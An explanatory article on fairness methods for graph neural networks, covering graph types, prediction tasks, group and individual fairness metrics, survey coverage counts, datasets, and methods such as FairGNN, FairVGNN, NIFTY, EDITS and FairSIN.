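# Which Graph Types and Tasks Do Fairness Methods for Graph Neural Networks Cover?

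## What are the graph types, the tasks and the kinds of fairness?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data about things and the connections between them. Its uses include travel-time estimates in Google Maps and recommendations at Pinterest and Amazon (Veličković, 2023, *Everything is Connected*). When the data is about people, the model can make more errors about those of a certain gender, nationality or age, or favour them. For example, a recommender might suggest fewer jobs to people of one gender (Chen, Rossi and colleagues, 2023, *Fairness-Aware Graph Neural Networks*).

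Researchers have proposed methods to address this since about 2019. Most assume a network of people that has one kind of tie and doesn't change over time, and they handle one of two prediction tasks. Much real data is different, such as data that links shoppers to products, data that links patients to drugs and diagnoses, and payments that arrive by the minute. Whether a method works on such data depends on the graph, the task, and what its designers meant by "fair".

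### Graphs and message passing

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, where each edge joins two nodes. In a friendship network, the nodes are people and the edges are friendships. Each node usually has features, which are numbers such as age or income. Programmers store the features in a matrix $X$, an ordinary table with one row per node. They store the edges in an adjacency matrix $A$, which has a 1 wherever an edge joins the row's node to the column's node and a 0 elsewhere.

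From $X$ and $A$ a GNN computes an embedding for each node, a list of numbers that represents it. The procedure is message passing, which Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, set out as a common description of at least eight existing models. In each round, or layer, the model computes a message from every neighbour of a node, combines the messages, and updates the node's own numbers with the result:

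$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \phi\Big(h_v^{(l)},\; \bigoplus_{u \in N(v)} \psi\big(h_v^{(l)}, h_u^{(l)}\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the representation of node $v$ after $l$ rounds (at the start, its features), and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. $\psi$ produces a message, $\bigoplus$ combines the messages by a sum, mean or maximum, and $\phi$ updates the node's representation. In practice, $\psi$ and $\phi$ are small neural networks with learned weights. The combined message must not depend on the order in which the neighbours are processed, because a node's neighbours have no inherent order.

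In an example graph of three people, Ana knows Ben and Ben knows Carl, but Ana and Carl have never met. Each person's only feature is their number of late loan payments, which is 8 for Ana and 0 for Ben and Carl. The message is the neighbour's number, $\bigoplus$ is the mean, and $\phi$ averages that mean with the node's own number.

| | Ana | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| After one round | 4 | 2 | 0 |
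| After two rounds | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Carl has never paid late, but after two rounds his number depends partly on Ana's record. Each extra layer extends the reach by one step, so after three layers a node has information about nodes three steps away, as Sanchez-Lengeling, Reif and colleagues explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks* (2021). Using neighbours' information often makes GNNs more accurate than models that use only the table, but it also causes much of their unfairness.

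Two standard graph neural networks recur in the fairness literature. The graph convolutional network (GCN) weights each of a node's neighbours by a fixed factor that depends on how many edges the node and that neighbour each have. The graph attention network (GAT) learns the weights instead.

### Six types of graph

The formula above treats all nodes alike and all edges alike, which suits a friendship network and not much else.

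| Graph type | Definition | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous graph | One node type and one edge type | Friends on a social network |
| Bipartite graph | Two node sets, with edges only between the sets | Users and the films they rated |
| Heterogeneous graph | Several node types or several edge types | Authors, papers and journals, with "wrote" and "appeared in" edges |
| Knowledge graph | Facts, each a triple of subject, relation and object | (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) |
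| Temporal graph | Nodes, edges or attributes that change over time | Phone calls in a town, each with its date |
| Hypergraph | Edges that can each join more than two nodes | Group chats, each joining all its members |

Some of these types include others. *Incomplete Graph Learning* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a homogeneous graph as one with a single node type and a single edge type, and a heterogeneous graph as one whose node types and edge types total more than two. A bipartite graph has two node types and one edge type, so it is a heterogeneous graph with the smallest possible total, three. A knowledge graph is also heterogeneous, usually with many relations, and its edges are directed. For example, a "born in" edge goes from Curie to Warsaw.

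*A Survey on GNN-based Link Prediction* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines a temporal graph as one in which each node and edge has a start time and an end time. One can add these times to any of the other graph types. The survey defines a hypergraph as one in which an edge is a set of any number of nodes. An ordinary graph is the special case in which every edge has exactly two nodes.

Because of this nesting, a fairness method that handles every heterogeneous graph will also handle a graph of users and films, but a successful test on users and films shows little about a graph of authors, papers and journals. Chen and colleagues keep the types apart for this or a similar reason. In their overview of methods, they give the recommendation method FairRec a tick under bipartite graphs and a cross under heterogeneous ones. For any method and graph type, there are three possibilities: researchers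 have tested the method there, they haven't tested it but its formulas would apply unchanged, or its definition of fairness has no meaning there.

### The tasks

Once every node has an embedding, a final function $f$ turns embeddings into an answer.

In node classification, the input is a graph, its features and the labels of some nodes, and the output is a label for each remaining node, computed as $f(h_v)$. A bank might use this to predict which customers will repay their loans. If the output is a number, such as an income, instead of a label, the task is node regression.

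Link prediction takes the observed edges and a pair of nodes, and outputs the probability $f(h_u, h_v)$ that an edge exists between the two nodes or will form. Friend suggestion is a familiar example. In link classification, the edge is already known and the output is its label, such as friend, relative or colleague.

Usage varies on this last pair. Veličković uses "link prediction" for both, and *A Survey on Fairness for Machine Learning on Graphs* (Laclau, Largeron and Choudhary, 2022) puts the existence of an edge and its value under one heading. Separating them is useful for fairness, because a rule about how often links appear between two groups does not determine which labels those links get.

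Clustering divides the nodes of a graph without labels into groups, such as the communities in a social network. Graph classification pools all the node embeddings into one and predicts a single label for the whole graph. A standard example is predicting whether a molecule is toxic.

### What counts as fair

Group fairness requires that outcomes or error rates be similar across groups that a sensitive attribute defines. It is the most popular notion for GNNs, according to *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (2025). Two numbers dominate the experiments. Write $\hat{y}$ for the model's prediction, $y$ for the true label and $s$ for the sensitive attribute, each either 0 or 1. Dai and Wang (2020), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, use the statistical parity gap and the equal opportunity gap:

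$$\Delta_{SP} = |p_0 - p_1|, \qquad p_g = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=g)$$

$$\Delta_{EO} = |q_0 - q_1|, \qquad q_g = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=g,\, y=1)$$

Here $p_g$ is the share of group $g$ that gets a positive prediction, and $q_g$ is the same share among the members of group $g$ whose true label is positive.

Some papers write $\Delta_{DP}$, for demographic parity, in place of $\Delta_{SP}$. Zero is the ideal value of both gaps.

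Suppose ten people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and five in each group would repay. The model approves six applicants from the first group, four of whom would repay, and three from the second, all of whom would repay. The approval rates are 60% and 30%, so $\Delta_{SP}$ is 0.3. Among those who would repay, the rates are 80% and 60%, so $\Delta_{EO}$ is 0.2.

One gap can be zero when the other is not. If only two people in the second group would repay, a model that made no mistakes would approve 50% of the first group and 20% of the second. Its $\Delta_{EO}$ would be zero, but its $\Delta_{SP}$ would still be 0.3. Which gap matters depends on whether one trusts the labels. If fewer people in the second group repay because of past discrimination, a model that matches the labels perfectly reproduces that discrimination.

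Both gaps are also zero for a model that approves everyone. *FairGSE* (2025) warns that methods which optimise only these gaps can end up labelling most nodes positive, which produces many false positives. Equality of odds is stricter because it also compares the groups on people whose true label is negative. A model that approves everyone still satisfies it, though, since its false positive rate is 100% in both groups. Low gaps therefore mean little unless the accuracy and false positive rate are reported with them.

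The definitions extend beyond yes-or-no predictions about two groups. For node regression, *FairProp* (2026) takes the average prediction in each group and reports the largest difference between any two groups. For link prediction, dyadic fairness compares links within groups to links between groups. For clustering, there is a measure of how evenly each cluster mixes the groups.

Individual fairness requires that similar individuals receive similar outcomes, regardless of group. For graphs, *FairExpand* (2025) describes this as giving similar predictions or representations to nodes deemed similar "under a specified measure". A lottery that approves exactly half of each group meets the group criterion of statistical parity, since $\Delta_{SP}$ is zero, but it can violate individual fairness by giving opposite answers to two applicants with identical records. The measure of similarity is hard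 to choose. Dong, Ma and colleagues, in *Fairness in Graph Mining*, mention node attributes, graph structure and expert knowledge as possible bases for it. Two people with the same income and entirely different friends are similar in that attribute but not in graph structure. Formal definitions of individual fairness compare either distances or rankings.

Dong and colleagues describe two more kinds of fairness. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would get the same outcome if their sensitive attribute were different. Degree fairness requires that a model serve poorly connected nodes as well as it serves well-connected ones.

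### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Deleting the gender column from a table removes gender from each row, except for what the remaining columns reveal. In a graph, a node's neighbours can also reveal its gender because connected nodes tend to share attribute values, a pattern called homophily. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001), a review of the sociology, sums this up as "similarity breeds connection" and describes the pattern in marriage, friendship, work and advice. In the data behind *Predicting Social Status via Social Networks* (2016), two users who followed each other were in the same regional group with probability 0.53, compared with 0.24 for two users with no connection. For universities, the probabilities were 0.135 and 0.018.

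Chen and colleagues measure the tendency with a homophily ratio, the share of edges that join two nodes with the same sensitive value. In Dai and Wang's two samples of Pokec, a Slovak social network, about 95% of edges join users from the same region. In their network of NBA basketball players, about 73% join two US players or two overseas players. The ratio has to be compared with the share that random pairing would give. For the NBA network that share is about 61%, because the two groups differ in size, so the network is only mildly homophilous. For the first Pokec sample it is about 54%. The ratio is also undefined on some other types of graph, such as a graph of users and films, because films have no gender.

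Suppose we delete the region column for every user, and 60% of people in one region and 40% in the other have a certain hobby. Guessing a person's region from whether they have the hobby is right 60% of the time. If the person has 25 friends, all from the same region as them and with hobbies independent of one another, guessing from the majority of friends is right about 85% of the time. Message passing computes this kind of average, so it can turn a clue that is weak and harmless in a single row into a strong one.

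Connections in a social network can carry information about gender even without homophily. *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender* (2017) examines networks in which some people strongly prefer friends of one gender, whatever their own. People in these networks can resemble their friends' friends without resembling their friends, and two rounds of message passing are enough to reach friends of friends.

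The experiments mostly agree. Dai and Wang compared a GCN with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network that sees the features and not the edges, over five runs each:

| Dataset | Accuracy, MLP → GCN | ΔSP, MLP → GCN | ΔEO, MLP → GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 65.3% → 70.2% | 3.8% → 9.9% | 2.2% → 9.1% |
| Pokec-n | 63.1% → 70.5% | 3.3% → 9.6% | 7.1% → 12.8% |
| NBA | 63.6% → 71.2% | 6.0% → 7.9% | 6.1% → 17.8% |

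Using the graph raised accuracy and widened the fairness gaps, although the NBA difference in ΔSP is within the spread between runs. Message passing is not the only cause of the wider gaps. When Dai and Wang gave the MLP a summary of the graph's structure as extra features, its ΔSP also rose, to 6.9% on Pokec-z and 10.9% on NBA.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage*, tested the effect of hiding features on German, a dataset of bank clients. Hiding only the sensitive feature left the predictions biased. They then hid the four features most correlated with it, and the GCN's ΔSP fell from 35.2% to 11.4%. Choosing the four by their correlation after message passing lowered it to 8.3%, because some features became correlated with the sensitive one only after the model had mixed in the neighbours' features.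 On a second dataset, Credit, the two choices gave identical results and barely helped (12.9% to 12.0%), so the amount of leakage evidently depends on the data. *FairSIN* (2024) gives a theoretical argument that message passing worsens the leak, but only for a two-valued attribute and assuming homophily.

Methods designed for tables are awkward to apply to graphs for two other reasons. First, Laclau and colleagues point out that changing one node's attributes or connections also affects its neighbours, so a repair for one person can alter the prediction for another. Second, the usual tabular notions of fairness ignore who is connected to whom. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with two graphs of the same population, one mixed and one with most edges inside the groups, which are indistinguishable under those notions.

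### Where a method can intervene

Pre-processing changes the data before training. On a graph, it can mask features, as it can in a table, but it can also add or remove edges to make neighbourhoods more mixed.

In-training methods, which Laclau and colleagues call in-processing, change what the model optimises. A common form adds a penalty to the training objective,

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{fair}}$$

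where $L_{\text{task}}$ measures prediction error, $L_{\text{fair}}$ measures unfairness and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the designer will trade away. For group fairness such a penalty requires the sensitive attributes of at least some training nodes, and people often withhold them. Dai and Wang cite a finding that only 14% of teenage Facebook users made their complete profiles public.

Post-processing corrects a trained model's embeddings or predictions without changing the model, so it suits people who cannot retrain it. Designers can also combine stages, for example by rewiring the graph and then training with a fairness penalty.

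The labels are open to dispute. Chen and colleagues list FairGNN, Dai and Wang's method, under post-processing, but Dai and Wang apply it during training. They train their classifier against an adversary, a second network that tries to guess the sensitive attribute from the embeddings.

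## How many methods cover each graph type and task?

Chen and colleagues sort 30 fairness methods by the type of graph each supports, the stage at which it intervenes and the task it is for. Their survey gives each method a row of ticks and crosses, and the table below counts the ticks in the 2023 preprint.

| Graph type | Methods | Link prediction | Node classification | Link classification | Clustering | Other | No task ticked |
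|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | 23 | 16 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Bipartite | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge graph | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Heterogeneous | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hypergraph | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All methods | 30 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Some methods appear in several cells because three cover both homogeneous and bipartite graphs and five cover more than one task.

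All nine methods for node classification have a tick only for homogeneous graphs. For every other graph type, the only task with a tick is link prediction. A hospital that wanted to label patients in a graph of patients, drugs and diagnoses would therefore find no method here. Twenty methods intervene during training, six before and six after. These figures count InFoRM, a framework for individual fairness, three times because it can intervene at any stage.

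### Errors and omissions

Some of the entries are wrong. FairGNN has a tick for link prediction and none for node classification, but Dai and Wang designed it for node classification. In their experiments, it predicts the working field of Pokec users and whether a basketball player earns more than the median. Chen and colleagues also call it "a framework for fair node classification" in the text of their survey.

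The entry for Bose and Hamilton's method, which filters sensitive information out of embeddings, is also doubtful. Chen and colleagues give it a cross under knowledge graphs, but *Fairness Amidst Non-IID Graph Data* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2022) lists Freebase15k-237, a dataset of general facts stored as triples, among the data used to test the method. It lists the same dataset for a method by Fisher and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues tick under knowledge graphs.

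Zhang and colleagues cover 20 works, 11 of which are also in Chen and colleagues' table. The two surveys agree on the tasks for eight of the 11, if recommendation and the prediction of edges or triples all count as link prediction. They disagree on FairGNN, InFoRM and MONET. For InFoRM, Chen and colleagues tick only "other", while Zhang and colleagues list ranking, link prediction and clustering. For MONET, a method that keeps embeddings uncorrelated with sensitive attributes, Zhang and colleagues list recommendation as well as node classification.

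If Zhang and colleagues are right in every case, there are 22 methods for link prediction instead of 21, ten for node classification, two for clustering, and three for knowledge graphs. None of these corrections assigns a node classification method to a graph type other than homogeneous graphs.

Eight of the 30 rows also have blank cells, which Chen and colleagues don't explain. In FairGNN's row, nine of the 14 cells are blank. Chen also led the work on FairNeigh, the only method with a tick for link classification, and even its row has blanks for heterogeneous graphs, knowledge graphs, hypergraphs and temporal graphs. A blank may therefore mean that nobody checked. In the counts above, a blank counts as no tick.

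The crosses are harder to interpret, because they don't separate untested methods from ones that can't work on that type of graph. Two methods with a cross under bipartite graphs illustrate the difference:

- FairAdj aims at dyadic fairness. In a graph of users and films, no link is within or between genders, so the definition breaks down.
- DegFairGCN aims at degree fairness, which still makes sense there because films have neighbours just as users do. Here the cross more likely means that the method is untested.

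Chen and colleagues write that it is unclear how techniques for simple graphs perform on heterogeneous ones, so their crosses are not evidence that a method fails.

Several rows list methods that are not GNNs, although the survey's stated focus is "solely on fair GNN models". FairRec treats recommendation as a problem of dividing goods fairly between customers and producers. Fairwalk modifies node2vec, an older technique that learns embeddings from random walks instead of message passing. Chen and colleagues say that some of the techniques come from other contexts, and that they judge how useful each would be for GNNs.

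The distinction between GNNs and other embedding methods matters most where the counts are small. Both methods with a tick for knowledge graphs correct knowledge graph embeddings, which need not come from a GNN. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, from October 2025, reports that no earlier study had evaluated fairness-aware GNNs on knowledge graphs. The number of fairness methods tested with GNNs on knowledge graphs was therefore probably zero until 2025.

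The table also leaves out methods that the survey's text mentions. The text cites seven works on recommendation with GNNs, none of which are in the table, so the table's count of five for bipartite graphs is too low. The text also cites one more work on heterogeneous graphs and two more on knowledge graphs, and adding them would double the counts for those types. The citations also need checking, because one of the two works cited for temporal graphs, HighAir, is a model for forecasting air quality.

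### What other surveys count

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Augmented Graph Learning*, cover 15 methods that combine graph learning with some other machine-learning technique. Examples are graph transformers, in which a node can draw on every other node and not only its neighbours, and federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data. The revised text includes work from 2026. The three surveys compare as follows:

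| Survey | Methods | Link prediction or recommendation | Node classification | Clustering | Graph classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2022) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Chen and colleagues (2023) | 30 | 21 | 9 | 1 | No column |
| Luo and colleagues (2025) | 15 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 2 |

Link prediction is the most common task in the two older surveys and node classification in the newest, but this doesn't show that the field has changed direction, because the surveys select different kinds of work. Chen and colleagues include many methods that produce general-purpose embeddings, for which link prediction is a natural test, while most of the methods in Luo and colleagues' survey modify a node classifier. The ratio between the two main tasks therefore depends heavily on which methods a survey includes. The surveys agree more closely that few methods cover anything else.

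Both entries for graph classification concern federated learning and address fairness between the participants that contribute data, such as hospitals, rather than between demographic groups. One measures how much the model's accuracy varies between participants. Luo and colleagues list only one method for graphs that change over time, FairDGE, which addresses differences between well-connected and poorly connected nodes.

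The tasks differ in other fields. Five of the works in Zhang and colleagues' survey fit none of the columns above. Two are about link analysis, which includes ranking nodes with PageRank, and three are about graph covering, which means choosing a few nodes that together reach as many others as possible. FairSNA, a 2024 survey of social network analysis that Pechenizkiy co-wrote, discusses link prediction, influence maximisation, centrality ranking and community detection. It finds that very few works in that field consider fairness.

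### The supply of datasets

Coverage is narrow partly because suitable data is scarce. Measuring group fairness in node classification requires a graph whose nodes have both labels to predict and a sensitive attribute. Most GNNs also need node features, and few public graphs have all three.

Chen and colleagues list 33 datasets. Five are bipartite graphs for recommendation, and the other 28 have one kind of node. The list has no knowledge graph, temporal graph or hypergraph, even though the table of methods has a column for each.

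Twelve of the 33 datasets are for node classification. Two are web graphs and one is a citation network, and in these three the "sensitive" attribute measures how well connected a node is. Three more are tables that researchers turned into graphs. The remaining six are social networks with real ties between people: two samples of Pokec, three Facebook networks and the network of NBA players.

The NBA network shows how weak the evidence can be. Dai and Wang built it by adding players' Twitter connections to an existing dataset of player statistics. It has 403 players, and half of those with known labels and nationalities form the test set, which is at most about 200 players. Roughly 53 of them would belong to the smaller nationality group, and changing the prediction for one of those 53 moves $\Delta_{SP}$ by almost two percentage points. Many of the differences between methods on this dataset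 are therefore likely to be noise, unless they are large or hold up over many splits.

Link prediction has more datasets, 23 in total, because the edges serve as the labels. Only 14 of them have a sensitive attribute that describes people, such as gender, age, region or political view. In six others, the attribute is the topic of a paper or web page, a product category or a type of food. The last three have no sensitive attribute listed. On Cora, one of the six and a citation network of computer science papers, a method that equalises links between groups recommends more papers from other subfields, which tests the mathematics but involves no disadvantaged group.

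Link classification has only one dataset, Hospital-cont. It has 75 people and 1,139 edges that record who was near whom, with job as the sensitive attribute. Chen and colleagues suggest that such datasets are scarce because this kind of data is closer to what companies hold, and because a fairness test also needs sensitive attributes on the nodes or links.

The newer survey fills few of these gaps. Of the 26 datasets Luo and colleagues list, 12 have no sensitive attribute, including all five for graph classification. The list does include three graphs of users and items with timestamps. Two, Amazon-Books and GoodReads, are anonymised, so researchers can use them to compare well-connected and poorly connected nodes but not men and women. The 2025 benchmark adds knowledge graph datasets generated from YAGO, DBpedia and Wikidata.

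Chen and colleagues propose a way to use graphs without node features, which include ten of their 33 datasets and most public graphs. A researcher can fill the feature matrix with random numbers, or with numbers computed from the graph's structure, and then train a GNN as usual. This would also make experiments easier to interpret. Real features often correlate with the sensitive attribute, so it's hard to tell whether a method has corrected bias in the graph or in the features. However, the proposal doesn't supply missing sensitive attributes, which are usually harder to get.

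### Graphs built from tables

Several of the datasets for node classification began as ordinary tables, with one row per person and no connections. Someone then compared the rows and added an edge between people with similar records. Luo and colleagues describe four of them:

| Dataset | Nodes | What edges represent | Sensitive attribute | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1,000 bank clients | Similar credit accounts | Gender | High or low credit risk |
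| Bail (also called Recidivism) | 18,876 defendants | Similar criminal histories and demographic attributes | Race | Reoffending |
| Credit | 30,000 people | Similar spending and payments | Age | Default in the next month |
| Income | 14,821 people | Social similarity | Race | Income above 50,000 |

These datasets are useful because they contain labels and legally protected attributes for thousands of people. The predictions also resemble consequential decisions that banks and courts make, unlike predicting a Pokec user's working field.

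Graphs built from tables are weak evidence about networks. Two defendants connected by an edge in Bail need not have met. The edges are computed from columns of the table, so they add no new facts about anyone. They can also create the problem that a fairness method then solves. In Bail, demographic attributes help determine which defendants are connected, and race is the sensitive attribute. If the edges tend to join people of the same race, some of that homophily comes from how the graph was built. A court with this data could avoid that part of the bias by not building a graph.

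The result also depends on how similar two records must be to get an edge. Chen and colleagues list 1,421,858 edges for Credit, and Luo and colleagues list 137,377 for the same 30,000 people. The smaller graph may come from a stricter cut-off, or one of the surveys may contain a mistake. For German, the two counts are close, at 21,742 and 22,242. Results on Credit from two papers may not be comparable unless both used the same graph.

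Research on some kinds of fairness relies heavily on this type of data. Zhang and colleagues list two works that use counterfactual methods. Agarwal and colleagues tested one, NIFTY, on the German, Recidivism and Credit datasets, and Ma and colleagues tested the other on Bail, Credit and synthetic data. Neither work used a network of observed ties between people.

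## How is group fairness achieved in node classification?

Researchers have compared fairness methods most thoroughly for group fairness in node classification on homogeneous graphs. The best-known methods are all designed to weaken the association between the sensitive attribute and the predictions.

### How averaging exposes a group

Averaging over friends can reveal a person's group, as in the earlier example of regions and hobbies. To see when this happens if some friends belong to the other group, suppose a graph has two groups of equal size. One feature averages +0.5 in the first group and −0.5 in the second, with random noise of standard deviation 1 around each mean. Guessing a node's group from the sign of this feature is right about 69% of the time.

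Now each node replaces its feature with the average over 10 random neighbours, each of which belongs to the node's own group with probability 80%. For the first group, the new mean and noise are

$$\mu' = 0.8(0.5) + 0.2(-0.5) = 0.3, \qquad \sigma' = \sqrt{\frac{1 + 0.16}{10}} \approx 0.34$$

The 0.16 is extra variance from the random mix of groups among the neighbours. The gap between the two groups' means falls from 1.0 to 0.6, but the noise falls further, from 1 to 0.34, so the separation (the gap divided by the noise) rises from 1.0 to about 1.8. The guess is now right about 81% of the time.

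The result depends on the number of neighbours and the share of them in the same group. With three neighbours instead of ten, the separation is slightly below 1.0, so averaging hides the group a little. With ten, averaging exposes the group only if the share of same-group neighbours is above about 67% or below about 33%. At 20%, the separation is 1.8 again, with the signs reversed.

Wang and colleagues prove a related result for a GNN with one layer. If a share $\chi$ of each node's neighbours belong to its own group, the gap between the group means is multiplied by $2\chi - 1$, which is 0.6 when $\chi$ is 80%. They conclude that lower homophily reduces bias. However, their bound covers only the means and leaves out the noise, which also shrinks as the number of neighbours grows.

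In *FairSIN*, a network trained to predict the sensitive attribute did better on features after a round of message passing than on the raw features.

### Training against an adversary

FairGNN, the method of Dai and Wang, consists of three networks:

- The classifier is an ordinary GCN or GAT. It computes an embedding $h_v$ for each node and a prediction $\hat{y}_v$.
- The estimator is a separate GCN that fills in missing sensitive attributes. It learns from the few nodes that disclose theirs, and it benefits from homophily.
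- The adversary guesses each node's disclosed or estimated attribute $\hat{s}_v$ from $h_v$.

The training objective is

$$\min_{\theta_G,\,\theta_E}\;\max_{\theta_A}\; L_C + L_E + \alpha\,|\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{s}, \hat{y})| - \beta L_A$$

where $L_C$, $L_E$ and $L_A$ are the prediction errors of the classifier, the estimator and the adversary. Training adjusts the adversary's weights $\theta_A$ to lower $L_A$ and the classifier's weights $\theta_G$ to raise it, so the embeddings come to reveal less about the group. Adversarial training is unstable, so Dai and Wang add the covariance term, which penalises any linear relation between the attribute and the predictions.

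The estimator makes mistakes, but Dai and Wang prove that the classifier still reaches exact statistical parity at the optimum. Each estimated group is a mixture of the two true groups, and the two mixtures have different proportions as long as the estimator does better than random guessing. So if embeddings have the same distribution in both mixtures, they must have the same distribution in both true groups.

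The proof also assumes that, within each true group, the estimator's mistakes are unrelated to the embeddings. Dai and Wang defend this by noting that the two networks share no weights. That defence is weak because both networks use the same features and neighbours. For example, a user whose friends mostly live in the other region may get both a wrong estimate and an unusual embedding.

On Pokec, Dai and Wang used 500 labels and disclosed the region of only 200 users. On Pokec-z, FairGNN cut the GCN's ΔSP from 9.9% to 0.9%, while accuracy fell from 70.2% to 70.0%. Removing the estimator made the gap much larger. Replacing it with a weaker one that ignores edges made it only slightly larger, which fits the theorem.

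FairVGNN, from Wang and colleagues, also uses an adversary, but it adds a mask over the features. The mask $m$ has a 0 or a 1 for each column of $X$, and a generator learns the probability of keeping each column. The generator minimises

$$L_g = \mathbb{E}\big[(d(h_v) - 0.5)^2\big] + \alpha\,\lVert m - \mathbf{1} \rVert^2$$

where $d(h_v)$ is the adversary's estimate of the probability that node $v$ belongs to group 1. At 0.5 the adversary is only guessing. The second term penalises masking, so the generator tends to hide only columns that help the adversary. Because the adversary works from embeddings, the mask can also catch columns that become revealing only after message passing. FairVGNN then limits the size of the first layer's weights, with a tighter limit for columns that the mask often hides.

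FairVGNN cut a GCN's ΔSP from 35.2% to 1.7% on German, from 12.9% to 5.0% on Credit (with a spread between runs of 5.2 points), and from 7.4% to 6.5% on Bail.

The German result is less impressive than it looks. The dataset has 700 good credit risks and 300 bad ones, so a model that called everyone a good risk would have an accuracy of 70.0%, an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 82.4%, and both fairness gaps at zero. With GIN, another standard GNN, FairVGNN had an accuracy of 70.2%, an F1 score of 82.4%, a ΔSP of 0.4% and a ΔEO of 0.3%. These figures imply that it approved almost every client. Its scores still ranked clients better than chance, since its AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) was 71.7%, compared with 50% for random ranking.

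### Flipping the attribute

Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, introduced NIFTY. It aims at counterfactual fairness, but most later papers judge it by the group gaps. During training, NIFTY makes altered copies of the graph in up to three ways: it flips the sensitive attribute, adds random noise to some of the other features, and drops random edges. The same encoder then computes an embedding $z_u$ from the original and $\tilde{z}_u$ from the copy, and the objective penalises differences between them:

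$$L = (1-\lambda)L_C + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_u\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}D\big(t(z_u), \tilde{z}_u\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}D\big(t(\tilde{z}_u), z_u\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the cosine distance, which compares the directions of two embeddings, and $t$ is a small extra layer. NIFTY also rescales a weight matrix in each layer so that a small change in a node's features cannot change its embedding much.

The definition of the counterfactual is the method's weak point. Agarwal and colleagues require that an embedding stay the same when the sensitive attribute flips and nothing else changes. A GNN that never reads the gender column meets this requirement, even if a person's friends and other features reveal their gender. Meeting the requirement therefore guarantees no more than deleting the column would. The noise and the dropped edges may remove further information, but they don't target information about the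 group. Dong and colleagues' survey describes a later method that builds its counterfactuals from more causal relations.

NIFTY had mixed results in tests by Wang and colleagues. Adding it to a GCN cut ΔSP from 35.2% to 5.7% on German, but only from 12.9% to 11.7% on Credit. On Bail, ΔSP fell from 7.4% to 2.4%, but F1 also fell, from 79.0% to 64.8%. With GraphSAGE, a third standard GNN, NIFTY raised ΔSP on Bail from 2.2% to 5.7%.

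### Changing the data first

The method in *EDITS* (2021) repairs the features and edges before training, so its output can go into any GNN. For each feature $m$ it solves

$$\min_{\theta_m,\,\tilde{A}}\; W\big(P_{0,m},\, P_{1,m}\big)$$

where $P_{0,m}$ and $P_{1,m}$ are the distributions of the feature in the two groups, $\theta_m$ controls how EDITS transforms the feature, and $\tilde{A}$ is the new adjacency matrix. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move one group's values to match the other's. If one group has the values 1, 2 and 3 and the other has 2, 3 and 4, the distance is 1. The distributions also take account of values that have spread along the edges, so the method corrects both features and structure.

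Considering new edges takes a lot of memory because any two nodes could be joined. Pokec-z has 67,797 users, so a full table of pairs has 4.6 billion cells, or about 18 gigabytes at four bytes per cell.

According to *FairSIN*, masking features and dropping edges also discards useful information. Its method instead adds the average features of a node's neighbours from the other group to the node's own features. In the illustrative calculation, a typical member of the first group has the value +0.5 and its other-group neighbours average −0.5, so the sum is 0. The sum is also 0 for a typical member of the second group.

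Many nodes have no such neighbours. In Pokec-n, 46,134 of the 66,569 users have no friend from the other region, compared with only 32 of the 18,876 defendants in Bail. *FairSIN* therefore trains a small network to predict the missing average from the node's own features:

$$L_F = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i:\,|N_i^{\text{diff}}| \geq 1} \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x_i) - x_i^{\text{diff}} \rVert^2, \qquad \tilde{x}_i = x_i + \delta\,\mathrm{MLP}(x_i)$$

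Here $x_i^{\text{diff}}$ is the average over the other-group neighbours $N_i^{\text{diff}}$. In theory the remaining signal is proportional to $1 - \delta$, so it disappears at $\delta = 1$ and reverses above that. On Pokec-n the network learns from the 31% of users who have friends in the other region, and those users may not be typical of the rest.

A simpler variant gives edges between groups a weight of $1 + \delta$ instead of 1. The full version corrects the representations at every layer and adds an adversary. With a GCN on Pokec-n, the full version reduced ΔSP from 3.8% to 0.6% and raised accuracy from 68.6% to 69.3%. On Bail, ΔSP fell from 6.9% to 4.6%.

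The evidence is mixed for *FairSIN*'s claim that neutralisation is the most important part of its design. Neutralisation alone gave a lower ΔSP than the adversary alone in six of nine comparisons, though the difference was often smaller than the spread between runs.

### What the methods assume about the graph

| Method | What it changes | Sensitive attribute | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairGNN | Training objective | Binary, disclosed by some nodes | Fixed |
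| FairVGNN | Feature columns and weights | Binary, on every node | Fixed |
| NIFTY | Training objective | Binary, a feature of every node | Fixed, with random drops in training |
| EDITS | Features and edges | Two groups, on every node | Rewritten once, before training |
| FairSIN | Features, representations or edge weights | Binary in the theory, on nodes and their neighbours | Fixed or reweighted once |

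All five methods also assume one node type, because they keep all features in a single matrix with the same columns for every node. None of them uses the time at which an edge appeared.

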